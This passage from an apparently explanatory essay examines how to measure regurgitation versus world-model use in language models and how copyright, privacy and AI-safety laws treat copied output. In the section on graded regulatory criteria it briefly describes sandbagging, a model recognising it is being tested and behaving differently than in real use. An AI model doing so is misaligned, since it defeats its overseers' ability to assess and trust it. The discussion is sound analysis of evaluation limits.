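| Average, equal weights | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Average, weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Average, weights of 10, 10, 40 and 40 per cent | 53.5 | 71.0 |

A publisher worried about copying might prefer the second set of weights, which puts model A ahead by 9 points. An engineer who needs right answers in unfamiliar situations might prefer the third, which puts model B ahead by 17.5 points. Both choices are reasonable, and nobody could determine which is right from facts about the two models.

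Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each does better than the other on at least one of the four measures. Real rankings are sometimes quite stable for this reason. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models on financial tasks by averaging nine measures, then repeated the ranking with single measures left out and with other groupings. The rank correlation with the original order was never below 0.974, which means that at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places. But *What are the best systems?* (2022) found that the third-best system on one benchmark fell to sixth when the researchers combined the task results by a method other than averaging. Anyone who publishes a combined score should run checks like these, though a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing.

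A single number also hides differences between subjects. Model B has an average robustness of 75, but it could still be weak in a subject that matters a great deal to some users.

| Robustness to changes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90 | 80 |
| Contract law | 60 | 95 |
| Drug doses | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 60 | 75 |

On these figures, someone who needs arithmetic should choose model A despite its lower average, and a hospital should probably trust neither model with drug doses. A profile can also leave a gap where nobody has a valid test. For example, state tracking can be measured in arithmetic but hardly in contract law. Anyone computing a single score has to ignore the missing result or guess it.

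*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) develops a profile of this kind for general abilities. It rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right. One scale rates how unusual a question is, because a model may answer a familiar question from memory. But a language model assigned the ratings using written guidelines, so this scale measures how familiar a question looks. That is weaker evidence that the tested model has seen the question than finding it in the training data would be.

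### Checking a score without a true value

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity (that they measure what they are said to measure), and only 16.0 per cent came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Most of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. A score for "world-model use" would have the same problem, because researchers currently disagree about what a world model is.

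Bean and colleagues advise testing the components of a complex ability separately. For example, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K require reading, reasoning and arithmetic, and a wrong answer does not show which of these failed. Bean and colleagues also say that combining several measures of the same concept can help when none is adequate alone. That might justify combining two tests of copying, but not combining a test of copying with a test of state tracking, because those are different concepts.

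The errors in the available measures also differ in direction. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers generally prefer missing some memorised text to wrongly flagging other text as memorised, so their figures for memorisation tend to be too low. The score for logic puzzles tends to be too high because it counts random mistakes as memorisation. Averaging the two would cancel the errors only by chance.

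We don't know the true share of regurgitation for any frontier model, so we can't check a score against it. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality tests, so they check whether a test agrees with other tests of the same trait, differs from tests of other traits, and predicts what people do. AI researchers can run the same checks on a score, and can also test it on networks they have built with a known mix of regurgitation and world-model use.

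### Networks built to have a known answer

A validation programme could first test the score on a lookup table, a rule follower and a mixture of the two. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses training data that would suit this purpose. Each example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A fixed rule sets most of the labels, and a coin toss sets the rest. The network has to learn the rule and memorise the coin tosses without being told which labels came from the rule.

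A coin toss matches the rule half the time, so a system that follows the rule perfectly would get half of the coin-toss examples right without memorising any. Three ideal systems would score as follows.

| System | Right on coin-toss examples from training | Right on new examples that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table that guesses when it finds no entry | 100% | 50% |
| Rule follower | 50% | 100% |
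| System that does both | 100% | 100% |

A scale from "table" to "rule" has no suitable place for the third system. If we put it in the middle, it gets the same score as a system that is right 75 per cent of the time on both kinds of example and does neither job well. We need at least two numbers, and Farné and colleagues report two separate error rates.

Research has found that networks with enough spare capacity can learn a rule and memorise its exceptions at once. In some designs, the training settings that were best for learning the rule made recall of the exceptions worse, but this conflict was much smaller in deeper networks tested on images. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also finds that rules and isolated facts compete for a limited budget of information. So rule learning and memorisation can trade off within one network, but a network with more capacity may do more of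 both.

A tester could also write a program that looks up 30 per cent of its answers in a table and computes the rest. If the table fails whenever a question changes and the computed answers are always right, the puzzle score will be exactly 0.30. If the computed part makes random mistakes a tenth of the time, the score rises to 0.36, although the program still looks up 30 per cent of its answers. A third component that adds numbers without carrying would show whether a measure counts this shortcut as proper addition.

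Some tools for such tests already exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how researchers can convert a simple program directly into the parameters of a network. Because they know how this network works, they can check whether a probe or an intervention describes it correctly. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides invented documents for testing measures of copying. Models completed almost none of these documents word for word before training on them, and after training they still completed almost none of those held back from training. So if a model can recite one at length, it has almost certainly trained on it.

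Another approach is to train a series of models that differ only in how strongly the training encourages memorisation. Zhang and Emami did this with six models and five benchmarks in *Memory Dial* (2026). They added 50 questions from each benchmark to the training data and kept 950 out. As they encouraged memorisation more strongly, accuracy on the added questions rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the questions kept out stayed about the same.

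A good measure of memorisation should rise along such a series, and a good measure of generalisation should hardly change. This would check whether a score moves in the right direction but not whether its level is right, because, as Zhang and Emami point out, the lowest setting is ordinary training, which already produces some memorisation.

A measure that passes these tests might still not work on large models. A frontier model may combine thousands of partial rules, and a measure that can tell one table from one rule may not be able to tell those apart.

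### When two measures disagree

The next check is whether different measures of the same thing agree. Two supposed measures of world-model use could correlate strongly just because larger models do better on both. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard statistical method for extracting abilities from benchmark results mostly extracted model size. Testers should therefore compare models of similar size or adjust for size.

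Measures of memorisation only partly agree. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared extraction with tests of whether a text was in the training data. The results broadly agreed, but one text that was easy to identify as training data could be extracted only about once in 100,000 attempts, so extracting it with 90 per cent confidence would take more than 230,000 attempts. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that a model can score high on extraction and low on a common form of counterfactual memorisation, or the reverse. When they planted leaks in language models, none of the audits they tried caught every leak.

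Measures of a world model can also disagree. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from their chess networks, then had a program choose moves that would make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. This was a poor way to force illegal moves, sometimes worse than letting the network choose the moves for both sides. When networks trained on the largest collections did make an illegal move in these games, the board read by the probe usually showed that the move was illegal. These networks would therefore get a high score on a probe of the position but a much lower one on a test of their moves.

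In most of the chess networks, Balogh and Jelasity found little sign that the board the probe could read influenced the choice of move. In the Othello experiments, however, changing the internal board changed the moves. A combined score would have to give priority to either the probe's result or the moves, and the moves seem the better choice if the purpose is to predict failures.

### Does the score predict failures?

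A score has to be repeatable before it can predict much. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes several checks on a composite score for AI agents. Only 80 per cent of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats, but averages over many tasks were very stable. The ranking on tasks the researchers had held back was also close to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.88. With 24 entries, that means about 17 of the 276 pairs changed places.

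Predicting performance on a different kind of task is harder. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether 23 models' scores on four commonsense benchmarks predicted their results on eight related tasks. They first predicted each result from the model's size and its scores on unrelated tests, then checked whether adding the commonsense scores improved the prediction for a family of models they had left out. The improvement was consistent for only a few tasks, most clearly questions about people's false beliefs and stories that require keeping track of physical objects.

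Versions of the benchmarks revised to remove known flaws predicted no better than the originals. A tester who removes shortcuts from a test of world models therefore can't assume that the new version will predict better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the real world.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with their 18 scales. They used each question's ratings, plus an extra rating for how hard the answer was to guess, to predict whether each of 15 models would get the question right. The figures below give the probability that the method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

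| Questions to predict | From ratings of the question | From a language model trained to predict success | From average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Average accuracy does no better than chance because it gives the same prediction for every question. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set, so a useful profile might be short. The predictions were less reliable for some of the stronger models, such as OpenAI's o1, for which the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so a tester would have to repeat the work for current ones.

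Nobody seems to have run such a test on a combined score for regurgitation and world-model use. A simple version would compare models of similar size that do equally well on familiar problems. The score would be useful if the models with higher scores for state tracking failed less often on new tasks.

### Secret data, tools and prompts

Developers of commercial models usually keep their training data secret, which affects some of the four measures more than others. A tester can change a problem or follow a chess game without the data. But a low extraction rate means little if the tester can't tell whether the model trained on the text, and tracing an answer to its sources requires the data. Che and colleagues note that some methods also require the tester to train comparison models, not just send queries. If an outside tester could measure only the last two properties of the invented models,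 with equal weights, model A would score 45 and model B 72.5, and the score would leave out the publisher's main concern. The developer could run the other tests for an auditor, who would need some way to check the results.

Search and other tools also complicate the score, because a model may copy a paragraph from a web page without having memorised it, or use a calculator to get a sum right without being able to add. The GSM8K developers gave their own model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues recommend building such help into the test so that every model works under the same conditions. For a combined score, the tester would need results with tools, to describe the product people use, and results without them, to describe the network itself.

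*TRAP* (2026) points out that whether a tester can extract a text also depends on the prompt, how the program picks each token, and the number of attempts. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of reciting a passage on each attempt, it will do so at least once in about 1 per cent of tests with ten attempts and about 10 per cent of tests with 100. A score for copying is therefore meaningless unless the tester fixes all three.

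### Training to the score

Once a score affects sales or legal duties, developers have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. A filter that blocks word-for-word copies would raise a model's score for freedom from copying without removing any memorized text from its parameters. Training the model on base-nine arithmetic would raise its score for robustness if the tester always used base nine, but might not improve its answers about drug doses.

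This can happen without any intention to cheat. Bean and colleagues explain that when many developers try to improve their scores on the same benchmark, they gradually adopt the methods that happen to suit it. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

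Testers can make this harder by keeping some tasks private and generating new ones for each test. This works well for puzzles and games, where a program can produce unlimited examples with known answers, but less well for law or medicine, where experts have to write each question and check the answer.

### Can a flawed score still be useful?

A defender of a single score could accept all these objections and still argue that an imperfect measure can be useful. People used thermometers long before physicists had settled what heat was. If a score reliably predicts which models will fail on new tasks, a hospital can use it without knowing exactly what it measures.

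This is a good reply, and the results of Zhou and colleagues give it some support. But it justifies using a score only for outcomes the score has been shown to predict. A score that predicts wrong answers about drug doses may not predict copying, and it would not show that a model understands medicine.

A tester could also choose the weights that best predict the outcome of interest. A tester predicting copied passages would probably give the most weight to the first measure in the example, while one predicting failures in unfamiliar situations would favour the last two. The publisher and the engineer would then each have a tested score, but the two scores could still rank the models in opposite orders.

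## Which laws already ask whether output is copied?

A score for copying or state tracking can help a regulator only if some legal rule depends on what it measures. Several rules in safety, copyright and privacy law already depend on whether a model's output, or the model itself, reproduces something that exists elsewhere. These rules differ in what must match and what evidence would show a match.

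### Public information under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since the start of 2026. The largest of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

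The definition excludes risk from information a model outputs if that information is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, presumably because a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone can look up. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

This exclusion compares the output with what is public, not with what the model trained on, so it does not test for regurgitation. Suppose a model works out a chemical process from general principles, without ever having seen it written down. The exclusion still applies if a public library has a book describing the process. If a model instead recites a confidential laboratory report that got into its training data, the exclusion does not apply, even though the output is regurgitated.

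An extraction rate is therefore of little use here. The relevant evidence would come from searching public sources for the same information, in any wording. String matching would miss a paraphrase, which could well count as "substantially similar". The searcher would also have to decide whether to count a web page copied from a chatbot, because the page is public but its text came from a foundation model. The Act does not define "publicly accessible" or "substantially similar form".

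It also sets no standard of proof for the exclusion. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. Developers choose their own methods and publish summaries of the results. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break this rule. A developer relying on the exclusion would therefore want a record of the public sources it found, and would probably not need to show where the model learned the information.

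The exclusion covers only information. A model that carries out a cyberattack by following a published recipe has done more than output the recipe, so on a natural reading the developer can't use the exclusion for that risk.

### Public facts that nobody has put together

The exclusion is hardest to apply when every fact is public but no source combines them. Suppose a dangerous process has five stages, and public sources describe four versions of each. Only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations works, and a model gives that one.

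A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because anybody can find each of the five descriptions. A regulator could reply that the information includes which versions belong together, and that no public source contains this. Choosing one combination out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The text of the five descriptions contains far more information than that, but someone using only public sources would still lack those 10 bits.

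The regulator's reading seems better. The exclusion requires a similar *form*, and twenty descriptions in twenty places are not much like one working plan. Selecting and combining sources is also a large part of an expert's work, and the law concerns "expert-level assistance". But the regulator's reading can go too far. Almost every answer a model writes arranges facts in an order that no web page has, so if any new arrangement were enough, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. The word "substantially" leaves room for a compromise in which trivial rearrangements still count as public but selections that take expert judgement do not.

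A copying score would be misleading here, because the model might recite all five descriptions word for word and score 100 per cent for regurgitation even though the dangerous part of its answer came from none of them. A more useful test would give one group of people the model and another a search engine, and compare how often each group finds a working combination. For real weapons, testers would have to use a harmless process of similar difficulty.

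New York's law has the same problem. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's exclusion word for word.

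The laws differ in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum is $1 million. Gluck adds that New York's regulators can make rules under the Act, so they might be able to clarify what counts as a substantially similar form. California's Department of Technology must review definitions in SB 53 every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. That leaves the legislature and the courts to decide what the exclusion means in California.

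### When a model itself counts as a copy

Copyright protects how a work expresses something, and generally lets authors control copying. EU law defines copying broadly, as reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". If a model can output a song's lyrics even though its parameters contain no file of them, a court has to decide whether the parameters contain a copy.

The Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs. The claimant, GEMA, collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany. The models had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was reproduction in the legal sense,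 even though the text existed only as parameter values. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court held that it does not cover keeping a work in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who wrote the prompts.

The court's argument about coincidence is an informal version of the reasoning behind a matched comparison, which could estimate how likely coincidence is by testing the models on similar lyrics they had never seen. That estimate would matter a great deal for a chorus of twelve common words, but hardly at all for a whole song recited in answer to a short request.

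The same chamber of the court extended this reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*, in July 2026. Suno is an American company whose model generates songs. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court prohibited four acts in relation to six compositions:

- copying them in the United States to train the model
- reproducing them in Germany by memorising them in the model
- communicating them to the public by offering the model
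- reproducing and communicating them in the model's outputs

The court applied American copyright law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It also ordered the company to disclose the scale of its use and found it liable for damages. The judgment treats memorisation and output as separate acts, so a filter that stopped the model from reproducing the six songs would address only the outputs.

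*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post, argues that the OpenAI judgment misunderstands machine learning and wrongly labels memorisation as reproduction.

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photograph agency, sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion but dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model, which Stability AI had trained outside the United Kingdom, was itself an "infringing copy". The judge held that it was not, because its parameters did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. According to ITLawCo, a consultancy, the rule is that a trained model is not a copy unless it stores or reproduces the protected expression in material form.

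The judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had examples of song lyrics that the models could reproduce, while the London judge decided the case on the basis that the model stored no photographs. A British court might treat a model that reproduces a particular photograph on request differently from the one in Getty's case. The courts do seem to describe the technology differently, since the Munich court was willing to treat parameters as containing a work in altered form.

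All three judgments come from courts of first instance, so none settles the law. In December 2025, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Higher German courts could also disagree with the Munich court's view of memorisation.

### How easy extraction has to be

American courts face the same question in many more cases. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and find that the statute and earlier cases give little guidance on whether a model is a copy. They expect courts to take a functional approach, deciding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this approach unsatisfactory as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the lawsuits,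 although he had no clients as of July 2026.

Under such a test, the number of attempts matters more than the amount stored. If a model reproduces a lyric nine times out of ten, extraction is clearly straightforward. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it would take about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the passage at least once. A court would have to decide whether that is still straightforward, and whether the answer depends on who is trying, since a program can make 3,000 attempts far more easily than a person can.

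The choice would greatly change the result for *The Da Vinci Code*. By matched comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of the book, but only 12.3 per cent could be extracted within 100,000 attempts per passage. A functional test might count even less, because few people would call 100,000 attempts straightforward. The larger figure might be more relevant under the Munich court's reasoning, which treated memorisation in the model as copying in its own right. But the songs in that case were easy to extract, so the judgment doesn't show how the court would treat text that almost never comes out.

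A tester could report a curve showing how much of a work the model reproduces after one, ten, 1,000 or more attempts. This would give the court a graded measurement, even though the court must give a yes-or-no answer. The tester would also have to report the prompts, because some reveal much of the text they are meant to elicit.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice of the European Union will soon rule on *Like Company v Google*, its first case about generative AI. The case is mainly about articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web, so the ruling may not resolve the dispute about memorisation.

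Like Company runs Hungarian news sites. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article at the centre of the case, about a singer called Kozsó who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise it. Gemini's answer described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. None of this was in the article, so Gemini did not copy this part of the answer from it. This part was not based on a consistent picture of the pool either, because a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

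Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about both the training of Gemini's models and the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed training in case it helped the Court. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he concluded that the text and data mining exception would in principle allow developers to train on protected works if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out.

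*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses the trained model in its hypothetical part, under the heading that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. Szpunar warned that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the Court follows his advice, it will not decide whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

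The Advocate General's advice on the chatbot's answers is more important for this case. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the publisher's control over copying depends on whether the chatbot got access to the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

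Any chatbot may repeat the fact that Kozsó had dreamed of dolphins for more than 20 years. But an answer that closely followed the article's account and only lightly reworded its sentences could infringe the publisher's right. Copying individual words or very short extracts is not enough to infringe, but paraphrasing does not protect an answer if the original expression is still recognisable.

A search for matching strings would therefore be too narrow, and it would also pick up names and other phrases that any report of the same facts would contain. It would be more useful to compare the article's expression with the answer's, setting aside the facts they share, though people would probably have to judge this. Testers could also ask readers whether they still want to read the article after reading the answer. But a plain list of facts might satisfy readers too, so a loss of readers does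 not by itself show that the answer reused the article's expression. Hannes Snellman notes that lost traffic alone does not establish infringement.

A single answer also matters less for one part of the publisher's right, control over making its articles available to the public. In Szpunar's view, a chatbot makes an article available only if the article's expression is *systematically* recognisable in answers to related questions. A tester could ask 100 such questions and report how many answers reuse the expression, though Szpunar set no minimum percentage. He would hold a provider responsible if infringement is inherent in its business model or if it has failed to take adequate measures against infringement, and he did not treat occasional accidents as decisive.

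He thought the conditions for infringement did not seem to be met for the dolphin article, because the answer did not appear to retain the article's expression and Google appeared to have suitable safeguards. The Hungarian court would still have to decide the facts. The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, but *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the Court follows most such opinions and will rule in the coming months.

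In a case like this, the evidence would include records of which pages the chatbot opened. An extraction test run without web access would be almost irrelevant, because a model that had memorised nothing could still copy a page it had just retrieved.

### Personal data inside a model

Privacy law also raises the question of what a model contains, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and left regulators to decide case by case.

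A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood that someone would obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it, and the developer needs a legal basis for processing the data it contains.

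Of these rules, the opinion comes closest to accepting the measures researchers use. It tells regulators to look at the developer's documentation, including how the developer selected the data and limited memorisation. It also lists tests of the model's resistance to attacks, including attempts to make it regurgitate training data or to find out whether a person's data was in the training set. A result like the extraction of names and phone numbers from GPT-2 would count against a claim that a model is anonymous.

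A low average rate may not be enough, because an attack that succeeds for one person in a million still exposes 200 people if the model was trained on data about 200 million. The opinion sets no numerical limit, so it is unclear how low the likelihood must be. A failed attack is also weak evidence that the data can't be extracted if a better prompt might have worked. The tests can be less demanding for a model that only a few employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

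If every employee of a company has an email address of the form firstname.lastname, a model may correctly predict the address of somebody who was not in its training data. That is not evidence of memorisation, so a tester would need a matched comparison here too. The predicted address may still be personal data once the model outputs it, so a company that uses the outputs could have duties under the GDPR even if the model itself is anonymous.

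EU law has since moved towards making anonymity depend on who holds the data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data in which codes replace names is not necessarily personal data for everybody who receives it. That November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR. This could help a company that uses somebody else's model and has no reasonable way of identifying the people in the model's training data. It would help much less if the model repeats a person's full name and phone number, because anybody could then identify that person.

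### What "infers" means in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This wording might seem to separate recitation from something more intelligent. California and New York define an AI model in almost the same language.

The AI Act uses the word "infer" mainly to distinguish AI from simpler software, such as programs that only carry out rules written by people. In everyday speech, to infer something is to work it out, but a system can qualify as AI under the Act because it derived its method of producing outputs from data, whatever that method is.

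The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, for example, exclude from the definition a traditional chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions by fixed rules, without learning from data. Such a program keeps an exact record of the board and uses it to choose every move. A language model that has learned to recite famous chess games falls inside the definition, even if it loses track of the pieces as soon as play departs from those games.

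Block's machine is a conversational example of the same point. People wrote its replies and the rule for finding them, so it would probably fall outside the definition. A neural network that had memorised the same conversations in training would fall inside it, although nobody could tell the two apart by talking to them. The classification depends on evidence of how the developers built the system, so a score for memorisation or state tracking has no bearing on it. The definition also has no degrees, so software cannot partly qualify as an AI system.

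### The same words from two sources

Some rules distinguish between a model that copies a passage from an existing text, either from memory or from a retrieved page, and a model that produces the same words without ever having had access to that text. A match without access is very unlikely for a novel but quite possible for a short technical instruction.

| Rule | Does the source of the words matter? | Reason |
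|---|---|---|
| Exclusion in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Both outputs are excluded if the information is public |
| Copyright in a model or its output | Yes | Words produced independently are not a copy |
| Press publishers' right | Yes | The chatbot must have copied the publication |
| Anonymity under Opinion 28/2024 | Yes, if the words contain personal data | The test is about people in the training data |
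| Definition of an AI system | No | Both models learned from data |

Copyright, the press publishers' right and the test for anonymity therefore concern copying or the recovery of stored data. The American safety laws concern whether information is already public, and the AI Act's definition depends on how the system was built.

None of these rules depends on whether a model has a world model. The exclusion for public information comes closest when a model combines scattered facts, because a good internal representation of chemistry might help it find the right combination. But a regulator would need to know only that the combination was right and that no public source had already made it, and a model could find it using a collection of shortcuts. A world model would also be no defence to a claim of copying, because reciting a chess book can infringe copyright even if the model keeps a perfect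 record of the board.

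## Would a graded score help regulators judge risk?

Regulators might still want to know whether a language model has a world model, because that affects how far they can trust a test result. A *graded criterion* is a rule that depends on a position on a scale rather than a yes-or-no answer. The argument for basing one on recall and state tracking is that measuring them might help predict how a model will behave.

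1. Regulators have to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.
2. A model that tracks the state of a situation should carry its abilities into new situations of that kind, and a model that relies on recall should not.
3. A measure of the difference would therefore improve regulators' predictions.

### Do the premises hold?

OpenAI agrees that tests leave much about a model's behavior in real use to be predicted. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, partly because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI says that its assessments can't definitively predict misuse and that they rest on assumptions that are hard to test. Deciding whether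 a model is safe to release requires prediction, although some other regulatory work, such as finding out what happened in an accident, does not.

The taxi networks provide some support for a link between tracking states and handling new situations. The network that could tell different states apart handled most detours, while the others usually got lost. But the successful network scored only 0.50 on the same-state test, so a regulator who relied on that test alone would have underrated it.

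A bigger problem with this premise is that it concerns abilities, while regulators also care about conduct. A model that represents its situation accurately may also represent that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term *sandbagging* for a model's ability and tendency to respond to a test very differently from how it performs under real conditions. Test results could therefore be a worse guide to the conduct of a model with a high state-tracking score, even though they may be a better guide to its abilities.

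Even if both premises hold, the score has to add something to what regulators already know. Suppose 20 of 100 models would fail in some new situation, and a score flags 15 of those 20 along with 24 of the other 80. Of the 39 flagged models, 38 per cent would fail, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. This improves on knowing only that a fifth of all models would fail. But if an ordinary test on unfamiliar tasks would have flagged the same 39 models, the score adds nothing. Gevers and Daelemans found that commonsense benchmarks improved predictions consistently for only a few tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether a score of this kind improves on ordinary tests.

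### Copied instructions can be just as dangerous

A recipe for a poison works equally well whether the model recites it from its training text or works it out. The risk of this kind of harm depends on whether the instructions are correct and whether the person could have got them elsewhere. California's exclusion for public information depends only on the second. A regulator who treated a high rate of regurgitation as a sign of safety would approve a model that recites a confidential laboratory report.

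Whether a model recites a dangerous answer or works it out still seems to affect what else the model can do and how to stop it. If a model can only recite one document describing a dangerous process, the developer can remove every copy from the training data or block that text in the output. Neither step would do much about a model that can work out the same process from general chemistry. The distinction therefore seems useful for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether one is necessary.

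Shortcuts can also be powerful. Llama 3 did arithmetic with a collection of partial rules and was usually right. For decades, programs called fuzzers have found unknown security flaws by feeding software many random or slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. The simplest fuzzers have no model of the software.

Attackers can also use a very unreliable model if they can check its work. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a computer system in only 2 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. The attacker can see which attempt worked and discard the others. A hospital using a model to choose drug doses can't do this, because a wrong dose can harm a patient. A score for how dependably a model handles new situations is therefore more relevant to hospital use than to attacks,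 and safety laws such as SB 53 are largely about attackers.

### Why not test for the danger directly?

Regulators could measure a dangerous ability directly, without determining whether the model repeats its training text or uses a world model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices try to simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The testers then compare the two groups' success rates to measure how much the model helps.

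Suppose 12 of 200 people succeed without the model and 30 of 200 with it. The model has raised the success rate from 6 to 15 per cent, an increase of 9 percentage points with a standard error of about 3. A regulator would learn more about this particular danger from that result than from any score for state tracking, and the testers don't need to know whether the model recited its advice.

Direct tests are slow and expensive, and each covers only one scenario. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Measuring how far a model uses a world model might help testers extend a result to similar scenarios. If the model's advice stayed good when they changed the equipment or introduced a fault, they could be more confident that it would help in a laboratory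 they had not simulated. But testers can make these changes as part of a direct test, without a separate score. The result is also easier to interpret than such a score because it concerns the danger the regulator is worried about.

### Compute thresholds

Most current rules for advanced models start from a much cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Gluck notes that New York uses the same threshold.

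For the main training run of a standard language model, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's.

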